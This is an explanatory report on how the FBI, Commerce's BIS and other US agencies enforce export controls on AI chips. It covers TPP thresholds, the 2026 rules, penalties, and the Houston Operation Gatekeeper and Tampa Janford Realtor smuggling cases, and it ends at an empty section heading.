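# How the FBI and the Commerce Department Investigate AI Chip Smuggling

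## Which agencies investigate chip smuggling, and under what law

AI chip smuggling is the export of advanced processors without the licence that United States law requires. Most of the smuggled chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. AI companies use thousands of them to train and run their models. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for more than 90 percent of data-centre GPU sales, according to Del Sozzo (2026). Smuggled chips usually go to China. The US government has restricted sales there since October 2022, arguing that the chips' computing power could help a rival military build weapons or run cyberattacks.

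Smugglers use front companies, which buy or ship goods to hide the real buyer, and transshipment, which means routing goods through a third country. They seldom ship chips directly to China under their real description. Diversion is the legal term for a controlled item reaching a buyer, place or use that its export authorisation does not cover. It can happen long after a lawful sale, for instance when a data centre in Southeast Asia secretly resells its servers.

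Several agencies share responsibility for stopping chip smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules and issues the licences, and its Office of Export Enforcement has its own special agents. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, also investigate. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) watches the ports. Only the Justice Department can prosecute suspects.

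### When a chip counts as controlled

BIS gives every type of controlled item a code. High-end AI chips fall under 3A090, and the servers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 is a matter of arithmetic. The main measure is "total processing performance" (TPP): the trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The official formula, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

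TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. Datasheet figures in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) already include this doubling, so they only have to be multiplied by the bit length.

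The H100, the Nvidia chip at the centre of several smuggling cases, has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. That figure comes from the later H200, which has the same processing performance and mainly adds memory, according to IFP's think-tank study *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the H200's speed as 989.5 teraflops on 16-bit numbers, which is multiplied by 16 to get the TPP.

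Only a chip's ordinary "dense" speed counts toward its TPP, as Del Sozzo explains. Marketing material often quotes a faster speed that some chips reach on data in which many of the numbers are zero. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Nvidia's B300 manages 4,500 teraflops at 8 bits, which makes 36,000, and 14,000 at 4 bits, which makes 56,000, so its TPP is 56,000.

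3A090 also covers smaller chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their "performance density", TPP divided by area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets this threshold if it is smaller than about 270 square millimetres. The Georgetown research centre CSET suggests that officials were worried about Chinese companies training large models on greater numbers of weaker chips.

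The thresholds have changed over time, so the date of a shipment can determine whether it was a crime. The first rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data connection of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, close copies of its banned chips with slower connections, and sold them to China lawfully. BIS closed that gap in 2023, so shipping an H800 could be legal one year and illegal the next.

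### The rules in late 2026

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the chip's code, where it is going and who will use it. Shipments to China need one. China, including Hong Kong, is in BIS's Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS treats Macau the same way for these chips.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on direct exports from the United States to China or Macau if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This made the H200 eligible for approval, under a long list of conditions. Other direct exports to China or Macau face a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS expects to refuse. So do sales to a Chinese-owned company in a third country and re-exports to China from a third country. The B300,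 with a TPP of 56,000, is far above the limit. The H100 is within it, but a seller who doesn't apply for a licence still breaks the law, because the January rule changed the chance of approval without removing the licence requirement.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licence requirements for advanced AI chips in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Previously, a case about chips sold to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur generally depended on proving that the chips had gone on to China, or that the seller knew they would. Now exporting the chips to Malaysia without a required licence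 can itself be a violation.

The other half of the rule covers chips that never reach China. A Chinese company can rent time on a data centre in another country, and until November an exporter could often supply that data centre without breaking any clear rule. Exporters now need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre giving companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than a set amount of computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the amount as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit equals about 758 H100s, a modest cluster by current standards. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

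The same rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS never enforced. BIS published the new text, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

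### Offences and penalties

The legal basis for all these rules is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its *Penalties* section in the U.S. Code lists ten kinds of unlawful act, including exporting without a licence and lying to a federal agency about an export. The list also covers people who never sign a shipping form, because it is unlawful to buy, store, finance, forward or negotiate over an item while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen. Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as the completed act, so agents can stop a shipment at the airport without weakening the charges available.

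Prosecutors often charge two other federal crimes, smuggling and money laundering. The smuggling statute covers anyone who fraudulently or knowingly sends goods out of the country contrary to any US law, or who buys, hides or moves goods beforehand, knowing they are meant for illegal export. Money laundering covers dealings in the proceeds. It also covers sending money into or out of the United States to promote certain crimes, including smuggling, so a buyer's deposit from Hong Kong can be enough before anyone has earned money from the scheme.

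| Offence | State of mind | Longest prison term | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking export rules (ECRA, criminal) | Willful | 20 years | $1 million |
| Smuggling goods out of the US | Fraudulent or knowing | 10 years | For an individual, $250,000 or twice the gain or loss |
| Money laundering | Knowledge or intent, depending on the form | 20 years | $500,000 or twice the value of the funds |
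| Breaking export rules (ECRA, civil) | None, for most violations | None | $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction |

The maximum sentence depends on which statute prosecutors use. In December 2025 the Department of Justice announced charges against two men in one Houston-based investigation (*U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). One faced up to 20 years in prison for allegedly conspiring to violate ECRA, and the other faced up to 10 for allegedly conspiring to smuggle.

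The maximum civil fine for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the shipment, whichever is larger. Commerce raises the $300,000 figure each year for inflation, according to the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties* page. If a company ships $2.4 million worth of servers to China without a licence, the maximum for that violation is $4.8 million. A false export declaration for the same shipment would be another violation with its own maximum. Twice the value is the larger figure once a shipment is worth more than $150,000, and a single server with eight H100s generally costs more than that. For large shipments, the civil fine can therefore be several times ECRA's $1 million criminal fine, though only a criminal case can lead to prison.

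It also adds forfeiture. A person convicted of breaking the export controls loses the goods, any property used in the crime, and the gross proceeds. A middleman who took in $10 million and kept $500,000 as profit can therefore owe the government the whole $10 million.

### What each agency can and cannot do

The Office of Export Enforcement has the most specialised powers. Under ECRA, its agents can demand business records, subpoena witnesses, search and seize controlled goods, carry firearms, execute warrants and make arrests. They can also run undercover operations and set up companies to do so, which is useful against buyers looking for a discreet supplier. If someone ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order compliance and punish refusal as contempt. The office is part of the agency that grants export licences, so it has ready access to licensing records and technical staff. However,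 it investigates little besides export violations, has a small force for the volume of trade it has to watch, and depends on Justice Department lawyers to bring criminal charges.

The FBI can treat chip smuggling as a counterintelligence matter as well as a crime. Its Counterintelligence Division looks for foreign governments and their agents, and a chip buyer with links to the Chinese state fits that mission. The bureau can investigate nearly any federal crime. In counterintelligence cases, it can also ask a special court to authorize secret surveillance, and it can obtain some bank and telephone records with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval. But the FBI cannot fine an exporter, block a company from trading or rule on whether a chip needed a licence, and it lacks a customs officer's power to open outbound cargo.

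HSI agents hold customs authority, and courts have long allowed customs officers to search goods crossing the border, outbound as well as inbound, without a warrant. HSI agents also enforce the smuggling statute and have long experience with money laundering, so they may be the ones to open a case that begins with a strange payment. CBP's uniformed officers use the same border authority every day at ports and airports, where they can examine, hold and seize shipments. They usually pass the criminal case to HSI or Commerce to build.

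The National Security Division, at Justice Department headquarters, oversees export-control prosecutions through its Counterintelligence and Export Control Section. The local US attorney's office normally works with it to bring the case to court. These prosecutors can use a grand jury to compel testimony and documents, and they decide whether to file charges and which ones, but neither office has a large staff of field agents.

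Congress meant these powers to overlap, and ECRA gives Commerce its enforcement powers "in addition to" those of other agencies. One crate of mislabelled GPUs can be an ECRA violation for Commerce, a smuggling case for HSI and a counterintelligence lead for the FBI. In the Houston case, the Department of Justice credited Commerce and HSI agents in Dallas and FBI offices in New York and Washington. The prosecutors came from the Southern District of Texas and the National Security Division. Each agency has a tool the others lack, but they have to coordinate. Otherwise two agencies can chase the same suspect without knowing it, and one can frighten off a target that the other has spent a year watching.

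### Working abroad, and working together

Commerce, the FBI and HSI can all pursue a case outside the United States. ECRA expressly allows Commerce to investigate abroad "consistent with applicable law", and the department posts export control officers at some embassies. The FBI and HSI have their own attachés. To make an arrest or search a warehouse in another country, all three agencies need the host government to act, or at least to agree.

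Commerce's particular tool abroad is the end-use check, a visit by US officials to confirm that exported goods are at the location, and put to the use, stated in the paperwork. As Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an inspector can confirm that the right chips are present only if there is a record of which chips should be there. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show past shipments, not what a building holds today. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues more broadly that chip controls assume someone can verify who is using a chip after the sale, but provide no way to do so.

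US export rules also bind foreign resellers. US officials say "the law follows the goods," so a Malaysian company that resells an Nvidia server to China can violate American law even if its staff never enter the United States. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign party by itself, but an arrest requires an indictment and usually an extradition. The United States has extradition treaties with Singapore and Malaysia but not with China, so it can't take custody of an indicted suspect who stays there.

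Within the United States, agencies coordinate their investigations through the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which President Obama created by executive order in 2010. Homeland Security runs it, with deputy directors from Commerce and Justice. Agencies use it mainly to check whether another agency is already investigating the same target.

A more ambitious effort, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, followed in February 2023. The Department of Justice's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* described it as a joint venture under the National Security Division and BIS, with the FBI, HSI and 14 US attorneys' offices in 12 metropolitan regions. It was meant to put prosecutors and agents from different departments on the same cases from the start. The National Law Review's *DOJ and Commerce Department Launch Disruptive Technology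 Strike Force* quotes the announcement as saying the strike force would focus on "investigating and prosecuting criminal violations of export laws".

It is unclear whether the strike force still operates. It held a two-day summit in Phoenix in February 2024, but the Department of Justice's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit* is now in the department's web archive under a warning that it may be out of date. The December 2025 announcement of the Houston case, exactly the sort of case the strike force was for, credits half a dozen offices but does not mention the strike force. This is thin evidence that it has stopped operating, since departments routinely archive old press releases. Still, the Houston case shows that the same agencies can work together without the announcement naming the strike force.

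### From a tip to a charge

Many cases start with export filings. Before a controlled shipment leaves the country, the exporter or its freight agent must electronically report what the goods are, what they are worth, and who is receiving them and where. BIS, CBP and the Census Bureau can search these filings, but the public cannot. An analyst might notice a three-month-old company sending several million dollars' worth of "computer parts" to a trading firm in Hong Kong. Other cases start with a tip from a competitor, a former employee or a distributor who became suspicious.

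If the goods are still in the United States, officers can hold them while they open the boxes and compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. Whoever wants the cargo back then has to explain it. A true explanation may end the matter, but giving a false one is a separate offence under ECRA and is often easier to prove than the original.

Next, agents trace the people and the money. They use subpoenas to get invoices and bank statements. They generally need a search warrant for emails and phones, which means persuading a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Bank records can show that an "American customer" received the full price of the servers from China a day before placing the order. Messages matter even more because they show what people knew, which comes up at trial.

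Investigators ask BIS for a licence determination, its formal finding that an item needed an export licence for its destination. For an H100 server, a BIS specialist identifies the chip, calculates or confirms its total processing performance (TPP), assigns the export classification code and applies the rules for the country and customer on the date of the shipment. Officials also search the licensing records to confirm that nobody had a licence. The finding becomes evidence in court, and the defence can challenge it. Since only BIS can make it, an FBI or HSI case over unlicensed chips normally passes through Commerce even if no Commerce agent worked on it. If the chips are already in China and can't be inspected, the specialist has to rely on invoices and serial numbers to establish what was shipped.

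Prosecutors then decide whether to bring charges. They may file a criminal complaint first, which allows a quick arrest, or seek an indictment from a grand jury.

### Proving willfulness, and the route that avoids it

An ECRA conviction requires proof that the defendant acted "willfully". In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court explained that this ordinarily means the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, even if he didn't know which law it broke. Prosecutors must therefore show that a smuggler knew he was not allowed to send the chips where he sent them, but not that he had read the entry for 3A090.

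The requirement is fair because selling a computer is ordinary, and the rules that make some sales criminal are long, technical and often revised. Without it, an exporter who misread a table could face 20 years in prison. The rules have also been unclear. Morrison Foerster describes a period of about eighteen months, from BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule until the rule's formal repeal, when it was uncertain which parts still applied. A defendant whose shipment depended on one of those parts would have a reasonable argument, but one who peeled off the Nvidia labels would not, which is why prosecutors emphasize fake labels, invented customers and messages about what to tell customs.

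Willfulness is hard to prove in a smuggling network. The reseller may say he thought the buyer was a Singapore data centre, the freight agent may say she copied the description from the invoice, and the one person who knew everything may be in Shenzhen. Nvidia and the server builders are even further removed, and they are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" of the plan, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. Under BIS's rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a company that sees warning signs must ask questions and may not "self-blind". Knowledge in this sense is enough for a civil case, but a criminal conviction requires proof of willfulness beyond reasonable doubt.

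So BIS has a second route, which requires no jury and, for most violations, no proof of intent. It sends the company a charging letter. The company can demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, but most settle. Besides imposing a fine, BIS can revoke licences and issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from trading in items covered by US export rules. If BIS believes a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary denial order without waiting for a hearing. These orders last up to 180 days and can be renewed, and ignoring one is a new violation. The government can use both routes in the same case. After a criminal conviction, Commerce can bar the offender from exporting for up to ten years, and can extend the bar to related companies to stop a spouse or business partner from continuing the trade.

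The Commerce Department also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign parties. Exports to them need a special licence, which is usually refused. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted or is likely to act against US security or foreign policy interests. This is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The committee can use intelligence that prosecutors could not show a jury, and can list a company whose owner is in a country that would not extradite him. But a listing applies to a company by name, so a front company can close the week BIS lists it and reopen under another name with the same staff.

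## The Houston network: Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper is the federal investigation of a network that bought Nvidia chips in the United States and shipped them to China under false descriptions. The Department of Justice announced the case on 8 December 2025 and valued the chips at $160 million or more, including attempted exports, between October 2024 and May 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty. Prosecutors described his conviction as the first for smuggling AI technology, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty.

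Much of the public detail comes from Hsu's plea agreement and from two sworn statements by BIS agents, Christopher O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong and Tyler Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Yuan. The agents only had to show probable cause for an arrest, which is much less than prosecutors must prove at trial. They did not name most of the companies, but The Wire China identified several from later court filings and business records.

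### Buying from Lenovo

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but it sat inactive until October 2024, when he began using a vacant office suite outside Houston to order chips, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. He agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. He acknowledged in writing that the products couldn't leave the country without a government export license, so it would have been hard for him to claim at trial that he didn't know the rule.

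In the first deal, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight GPUs, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. On 12 November he travelled to North Carolina to inspect the boards. His shipping papers listed them as "Computer Servers". Later that month a courier flew the boards from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

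The second buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. On 15 January 2025 it wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a $1.5 million deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. Fox writes that the network claimed to have customers in the United States, Thailand or Taiwan because sales to them would not need a BIS licence.

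Fortune Global seems to belong to Shengda Global Service Technology, a data-centre logistics company in Shenzhen. The Wire China found that someone had set up Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address, and that a supplier had described the company as a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. Shengda did not respond to the outlet's questions. Neither company was among the defendants the Justice Department announced.

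Altogether, Hao Global received more than $50 million that originated in China, much of it through intermediaries elsewhere in Asia. Covering Katy News puts Hsu's payments to his supplier at $53 million, and Fox says he bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs. These amounts are far below the headline figure of $160 million, a large part of which seems to be orders that he never completed.

The Thai order was one of them. Hsu and Lenovo had split it into three parts. BIS agents stopped the first, which contained 32 baseboards, in Atlanta on 24 February 2025. The shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to court documents quoted in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. At the order's average price, the 32 boards were worth about $5.9 million.

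Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. The company told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and that it had cooperated fully with the authorities. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the chip verification study discussed earlier, asked whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advised sellers to consider asking for end-user certificates and to check who will use the chips even when the customer is American. A certificate would have done little here because Hsu was willing to falsify documents, though a visit to his office might have helped more.

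### The relabelling warehouses

Hsu lost a shipment in the Atlanta stop, but the scheme continued. Eighteen days later, Hao Global arranged another pickup from Lenovo, and the chips reached a New York warehouse the next day. A Chinese logistics company had asked for them to be sent there. A representative of the American firm running the warehouse told agents that this customer's orders listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, but not their contents.

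Whenever a shipment arrived, the Chinese company sent "engineers" to test and inspect it. O'Neill alleges that Gong actually hired them to hide Nvidia's name. Gong is a Chinese citizen in his forties who lives in Brooklyn. He once worked as an engineer at IBM, and he owns a small company that provides IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses.

According to O'Neill, Gong organised the crew through an encrypted group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". He posted addresses and work days, lent one engineer his car and paid him in cash or by cheque. In late April, one member of the chat reported finishing 60 units in a day. Another asked for measurements so that the new labels would cover both the barcode and the Nvidia trademark. The labels carried an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and described the boards as adapters. The engineer told agents that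 Gong never explained why they were relabelling the boards, but that he suspected "it was not a good thing". The engineer had seen videos about the export restrictions.

Agents learned on 10 May 2025 that 14 pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse, that 26 more were on the way, and that two engineers would come on 12 May. An undercover BIS agent went there that day and asked one of the men, in Mandarin, why he was changing the labels. He replied that it was for "export purposes" and that they shouldn't discuss what the export problems were. The next day, BIS removed equipment worth more than $30 million.

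It isn't clear who first told agents about the warehouse. O'Neill writes that they got the details by interviewing the logistics firm's representative, while Grunewald told The Wire China that a person had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart". Either way, the export filings don't seem to have alerted them. A New York shipping company had been declaring "adapter" shipments since 12 March, leaving the classification code blank and claiming that no licence was required. The stated destination was an air freight facility near Toronto's airport.

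Fox says agents searched these filings in May, when the false declarations had been in a government database for two months. They also found papers for a March shipment of 23 "Sandkyan" adapters to the Hong Kong logistics company. The invoice listed a Colorado company as the American seller, but when agents visited its address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company.

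### The $1 million ransom

BIS had the New Jersey shipment, but the people waiting for it thought the undercover agent had stolen it. A second Colorado company sent the warehouse's owner a legal demand for the goods, and on 20 May the agent contacted a man linked to Fortune Global. The man offered to pay for the goods' return, and they agreed on $1 million, payable into a Houston bank account that the government had set up. The man asked for a fictitious invoice to justify the payment and wanted his own people to inspect the chips before he paid.

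Fox alleges that Yuan provided the inspectors. Yuan, a Canadian citizen, heads Asiacom Americas, a data-centre services company in Virginia whose parent is in Beijing. On 21 May, a senior employee of the parent added him to a group chat about recovering the equipment. When someone asked whether the parent could write the cheque, Yuan answered that $1 million was a large and difficult amount, but he sent the names of six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for his company. Another member asked him to tell the inspectors not to reveal where the merchandise was going or mention anyone in China, and Yuan replied, "Alright."

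On 27 May undercover agents watched the inspectors open every box and check the contents against an inventory that included 91 H200 baseboards and 43 modules of the older A100 chip. The inspectors' instructions included photographs of Nvidia labels and of boards relabelled as SANDKYAN. The $1 million arrived that day. The agent said it was too late to load the cargo, so three trucks came the next morning, and this time BIS detained the goods openly. One member of the chat wrote, "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone."

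BIS then sent a detention notice to a lawyer who had been waiting outside the warehouse, and the group began looking for a legitimate buyer to put on the paperwork. According to Fox, members discussed making Asiacom Americas the customer and wrote suitable end uses for the forms, such as spare parts for American users. A planning document in the chat described the second Colorado company as a shell that could not withstand close BIS scrutiny, and suggested building a simple website for it.

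The ruse gave investigators more evidence than a seizure alone would have. If agents seize a pallet of mislabelled boards, its owners can disown it. These owners believed they were dealing with a thief, so they listed what they had lost, sent people to identify it and paid to get it back. The invoice named a fake company, but these actions tied the boards to particular people in Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Virginia.

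Investigators also had a source inside Yuan's company, an employee who told them about 85 A100s stored at its Virginia office and sent them photographs. Someone in the Shenzhen group told the employee to cut off the Nvidia labels and stick on false ones. The employee understood that Yuan had agreed to removing the labels but not to replacing them, because Yuan worried that fake labels would look suspicious. Agents followed the boxes to a New Jersey warehouse whose staff said it handled only imports. The paperwork there listed the chips as "Contactor controllers" bound for a company in Germany. After the agents' visit, the destination on the paperwork changed to Taiwan. BIS stopped the shipment, worth about $663,000, on 6 June. It came with end-user certificates signed by a company in Singapore.

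### What each agency contributed

BIS, HSI and the FBI shared the investigation, but BIS did most of the work described in the two sworn statements. Its agents stopped the Atlanta shipment, went undercover, detained the goods and checked that nobody had a licence for them. O'Neill works in its New York office and Fox at a post in San Antonio, so the BIS effort extended beyond the Dallas office that the Justice Department credited.

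Both agents name HSI and the FBI as fellow investigators, and Fox says some of his information came from HSI, but neither agent describes a particular step that either agency took. The two agencies may still have done a good deal, since agents leave out whatever they don't need for an arrest. Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI's Counterintelligence Division said the case showed the importance of cooperation between agencies. His division's involvement suggests the FBI also saw the case as a possible intelligence matter.

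The department says the government seized over $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash. The New Jersey goods, the 85 A100s, the Atlanta boards and the ransom total roughly $38 million, so either there were other seizures or the department valued the goods differently.

Around 7,000 chips is a small number for a leading AI company, which may need hundreds of thousands to train a model. But it is about nine times the remote-access limit in BIS's November 2026 rule. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that quantities like these could go to research institutions or to military users who run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes the military use, saying China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications. Heim was more struck that the network did its relabelling in New Jersey, "where law enforcement is much more active", when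 many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore. He wondered how many similar networks there were.

### The pleas and the delayed trial

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, two months before the case became public. Hsu faces up to 10 years in prison for smuggling and five for the false export information, and the company faces a fine of up to twice what it gained from the offence. Hsu agreed to cooperate, which could reduce his sentence. CyberScoop reports that his plea agreement also included a warning that he could lose his American citizenship and be deported. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026 and let him stay on bond until then. No sentence appears to be public. Courts often wait to sentence a cooperating defendant until he has testified against the other defendants.

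Agents arrested Yuan in Virginia on 28 November and Gong in New York on 3 December. Yuan is charged with conspiring to violate ECRA, and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods out of the country. Both were in custody when the department announced the case.

The two charges require different proof. Prosecutors must show that Gong acted fraudulently or knowingly, and he will find it hard to give an innocent reason for organising crews to cover up a trademark. Yuan's case is less clear, because an ECRA conviction requires willfulness and some of his messages can be read in two ways. After the detention, he wrote that the company needed to work out its response "based on the facts". When colleagues proposed naming his company as the buyer, he objected that the dates were wrong and asked, "wouldn't it be quite obvious?" Fox reads this as asking whether the story would fool BIS, but a defence lawyer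 could say that Yuan was trying to talk his colleagues out of the proposal. The instruction not to mention China, and his "Alright", are harder to explain away.

The trial was due to begin on 15 June 2026 before Judge Kenneth Hoyt in Houston, but he postponed it without setting a new date. As of mid-June, neither man had been convicted. By then, the arguments in court were about something that had happened within hours of the department's announcement.

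### The H200 announcement

On 8 December, prosecutors described the H100 and H200 as "the building blocks of AI superiority". The same day, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. The government planned to take 25 percent of the revenue. According to a person familiar with the discussions, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), Trump saw a lower security risk because the Chinese company Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance.

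This was awkward for the prosecution, because a jury might wonder why a man should go to prison for sending the H200 to China if the president thought it was safe to sell it there. In its version of the Department of Justice announcement, the Houston US attorney's office said that exporting the chips to China was "strictly prohibited". Those words were still on the page after the office updated it on 28 January 2026, although BIS had by then agreed to consider licences case by case.

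Lawyers for one defendant argued that more information about Trump's deliberations with Nvidia and China might prove their client's innocence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). In early June, Judge Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over nonpublic White House material on the policy. He reasoned that the president and the Justice Department together form the government's prosecuting arm. He had indicated that he would dismiss the case if prosecutors refused. The department replied that the communications were privileged.

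Late on 15 June, Hoyt reversed himself and ruled that prosecutors had met their obligations without the White House records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The ruling removed the immediate threat of dismissal, though the defence can still raise the policy change to a jury. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was "sending mixed messages" about the importance of the controls. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the National Security Division, suggested calling a Commerce licensing officer to testify that the president's comments had not changed the policy in force at the time.

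The prosecutors have the better legal argument. The alleged exports ended months before Trump's post, and the network had no licence, which H200 exports to China still require. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department has to prosecute violations of the laws "as they existed". She added that smuggled chips go to unknown uses, with nobody accountable for them. Licensing allows officials to check the buyer and attach conditions. Buyers can avoid those conditions on a black market, so people who support selling H200s to China have good reason to want smugglers prosecuted.

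But the announcement may still weaken the case in practice. Prosecutors presented the case as a matter of national survival. The US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, said that "the country that controls AI technology will control the future." Presenting it as a case about lying to the government would have been safer, because no change in chip policy can affect that argument. At sentencing, a judge may also take the harm less seriously because the government has since offered to license the same chip.

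Permission to sell did not quickly lead to sales. On 24 February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified to a House committee about the new policy. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China under it. Chinese regulators may have contributed to the delay. CyberScoop cited a December Financial Times report that they were discussing an approval process in which buyers would have to explain why domestic chips wouldn't do. In mid-June, Bloomberg Tax reported that Trump's new policy, including the 25 percent share, was still under negotiation with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

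The Wire China suggested that legal sales might reduce the smuggling of H200s. Legal sales could have that effect only once buyers could get the chips, and they would not help anyone who wanted Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell processors, which remained restricted.

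## Front companies in Florida and California

In Tampa, Florida, prosecutors have charged a supplier along with his customers, whereas nothing in the court documents from the Houston case suggests that the supplier knew its chips were going to China. A later case in California has one defendant and a far larger headline figure. In both the Florida and California cases, the government alleges that an American company bought chips in the United States and sent them to China through Southeast Asia.

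### Janford Realtor

Prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, was a front for buying Nvidia chips and exporting them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors say the conspiracy ran from September 2023 to November 2025.

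Hon Ning Ho, a US citizen born in Hong Kong, and Cham Li, a Chinese citizen living in California, owned and controlled Janford. The other two defendants are Jing Chen, a Chinese citizen in Tampa on a student visa, and Brian Raymond, an American who ran an electronics company in Alabama. Agents arrested all four on 19 November 2025.

*Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) describes the method alleged in the indictment. According to the indictment, Ho, Chen and Li first found customers in China, then placed orders through Janford and another American company. Ho and others allegedly bought the chips from several suppliers, including Raymond, whose company had a licence to distribute Nvidia products. Gerut identified the company as Bitworks from Raymond's LinkedIn page. Raymond did not respond to her requests for comment, and she could not get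 a response from the other three.

The indictment covers four exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 dates from 2020 and has a TPP of 4,992, barely above the threshold. Together, the 400 chips have about the processing performance of 126 H100s. Law enforcement stopped the other two exports, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s.

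All four defendants face charges of conspiring to violate ECRA and conspiring to launder money. The number of further counts varies:

| Defendant | ECRA violations | Smuggling | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Raymond | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Li | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chen | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ho's four ECRA counts match the four exports. The others probably face fewer because prosecutors tie them to only some of the shipments.

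HSI and BIS investigated with the Defense Criminal Investigative Service (DCIS), which belongs to the Pentagon's inspector general. The department did not credit the FBI or explain how the agents found the network. They may have been watching Janford before they stopped the third export, or stopping it may have led them to the A100s, which had already been shipped. Fortune (2026) still described the shipments as alleged in May 2026.

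### Earthmade Computer

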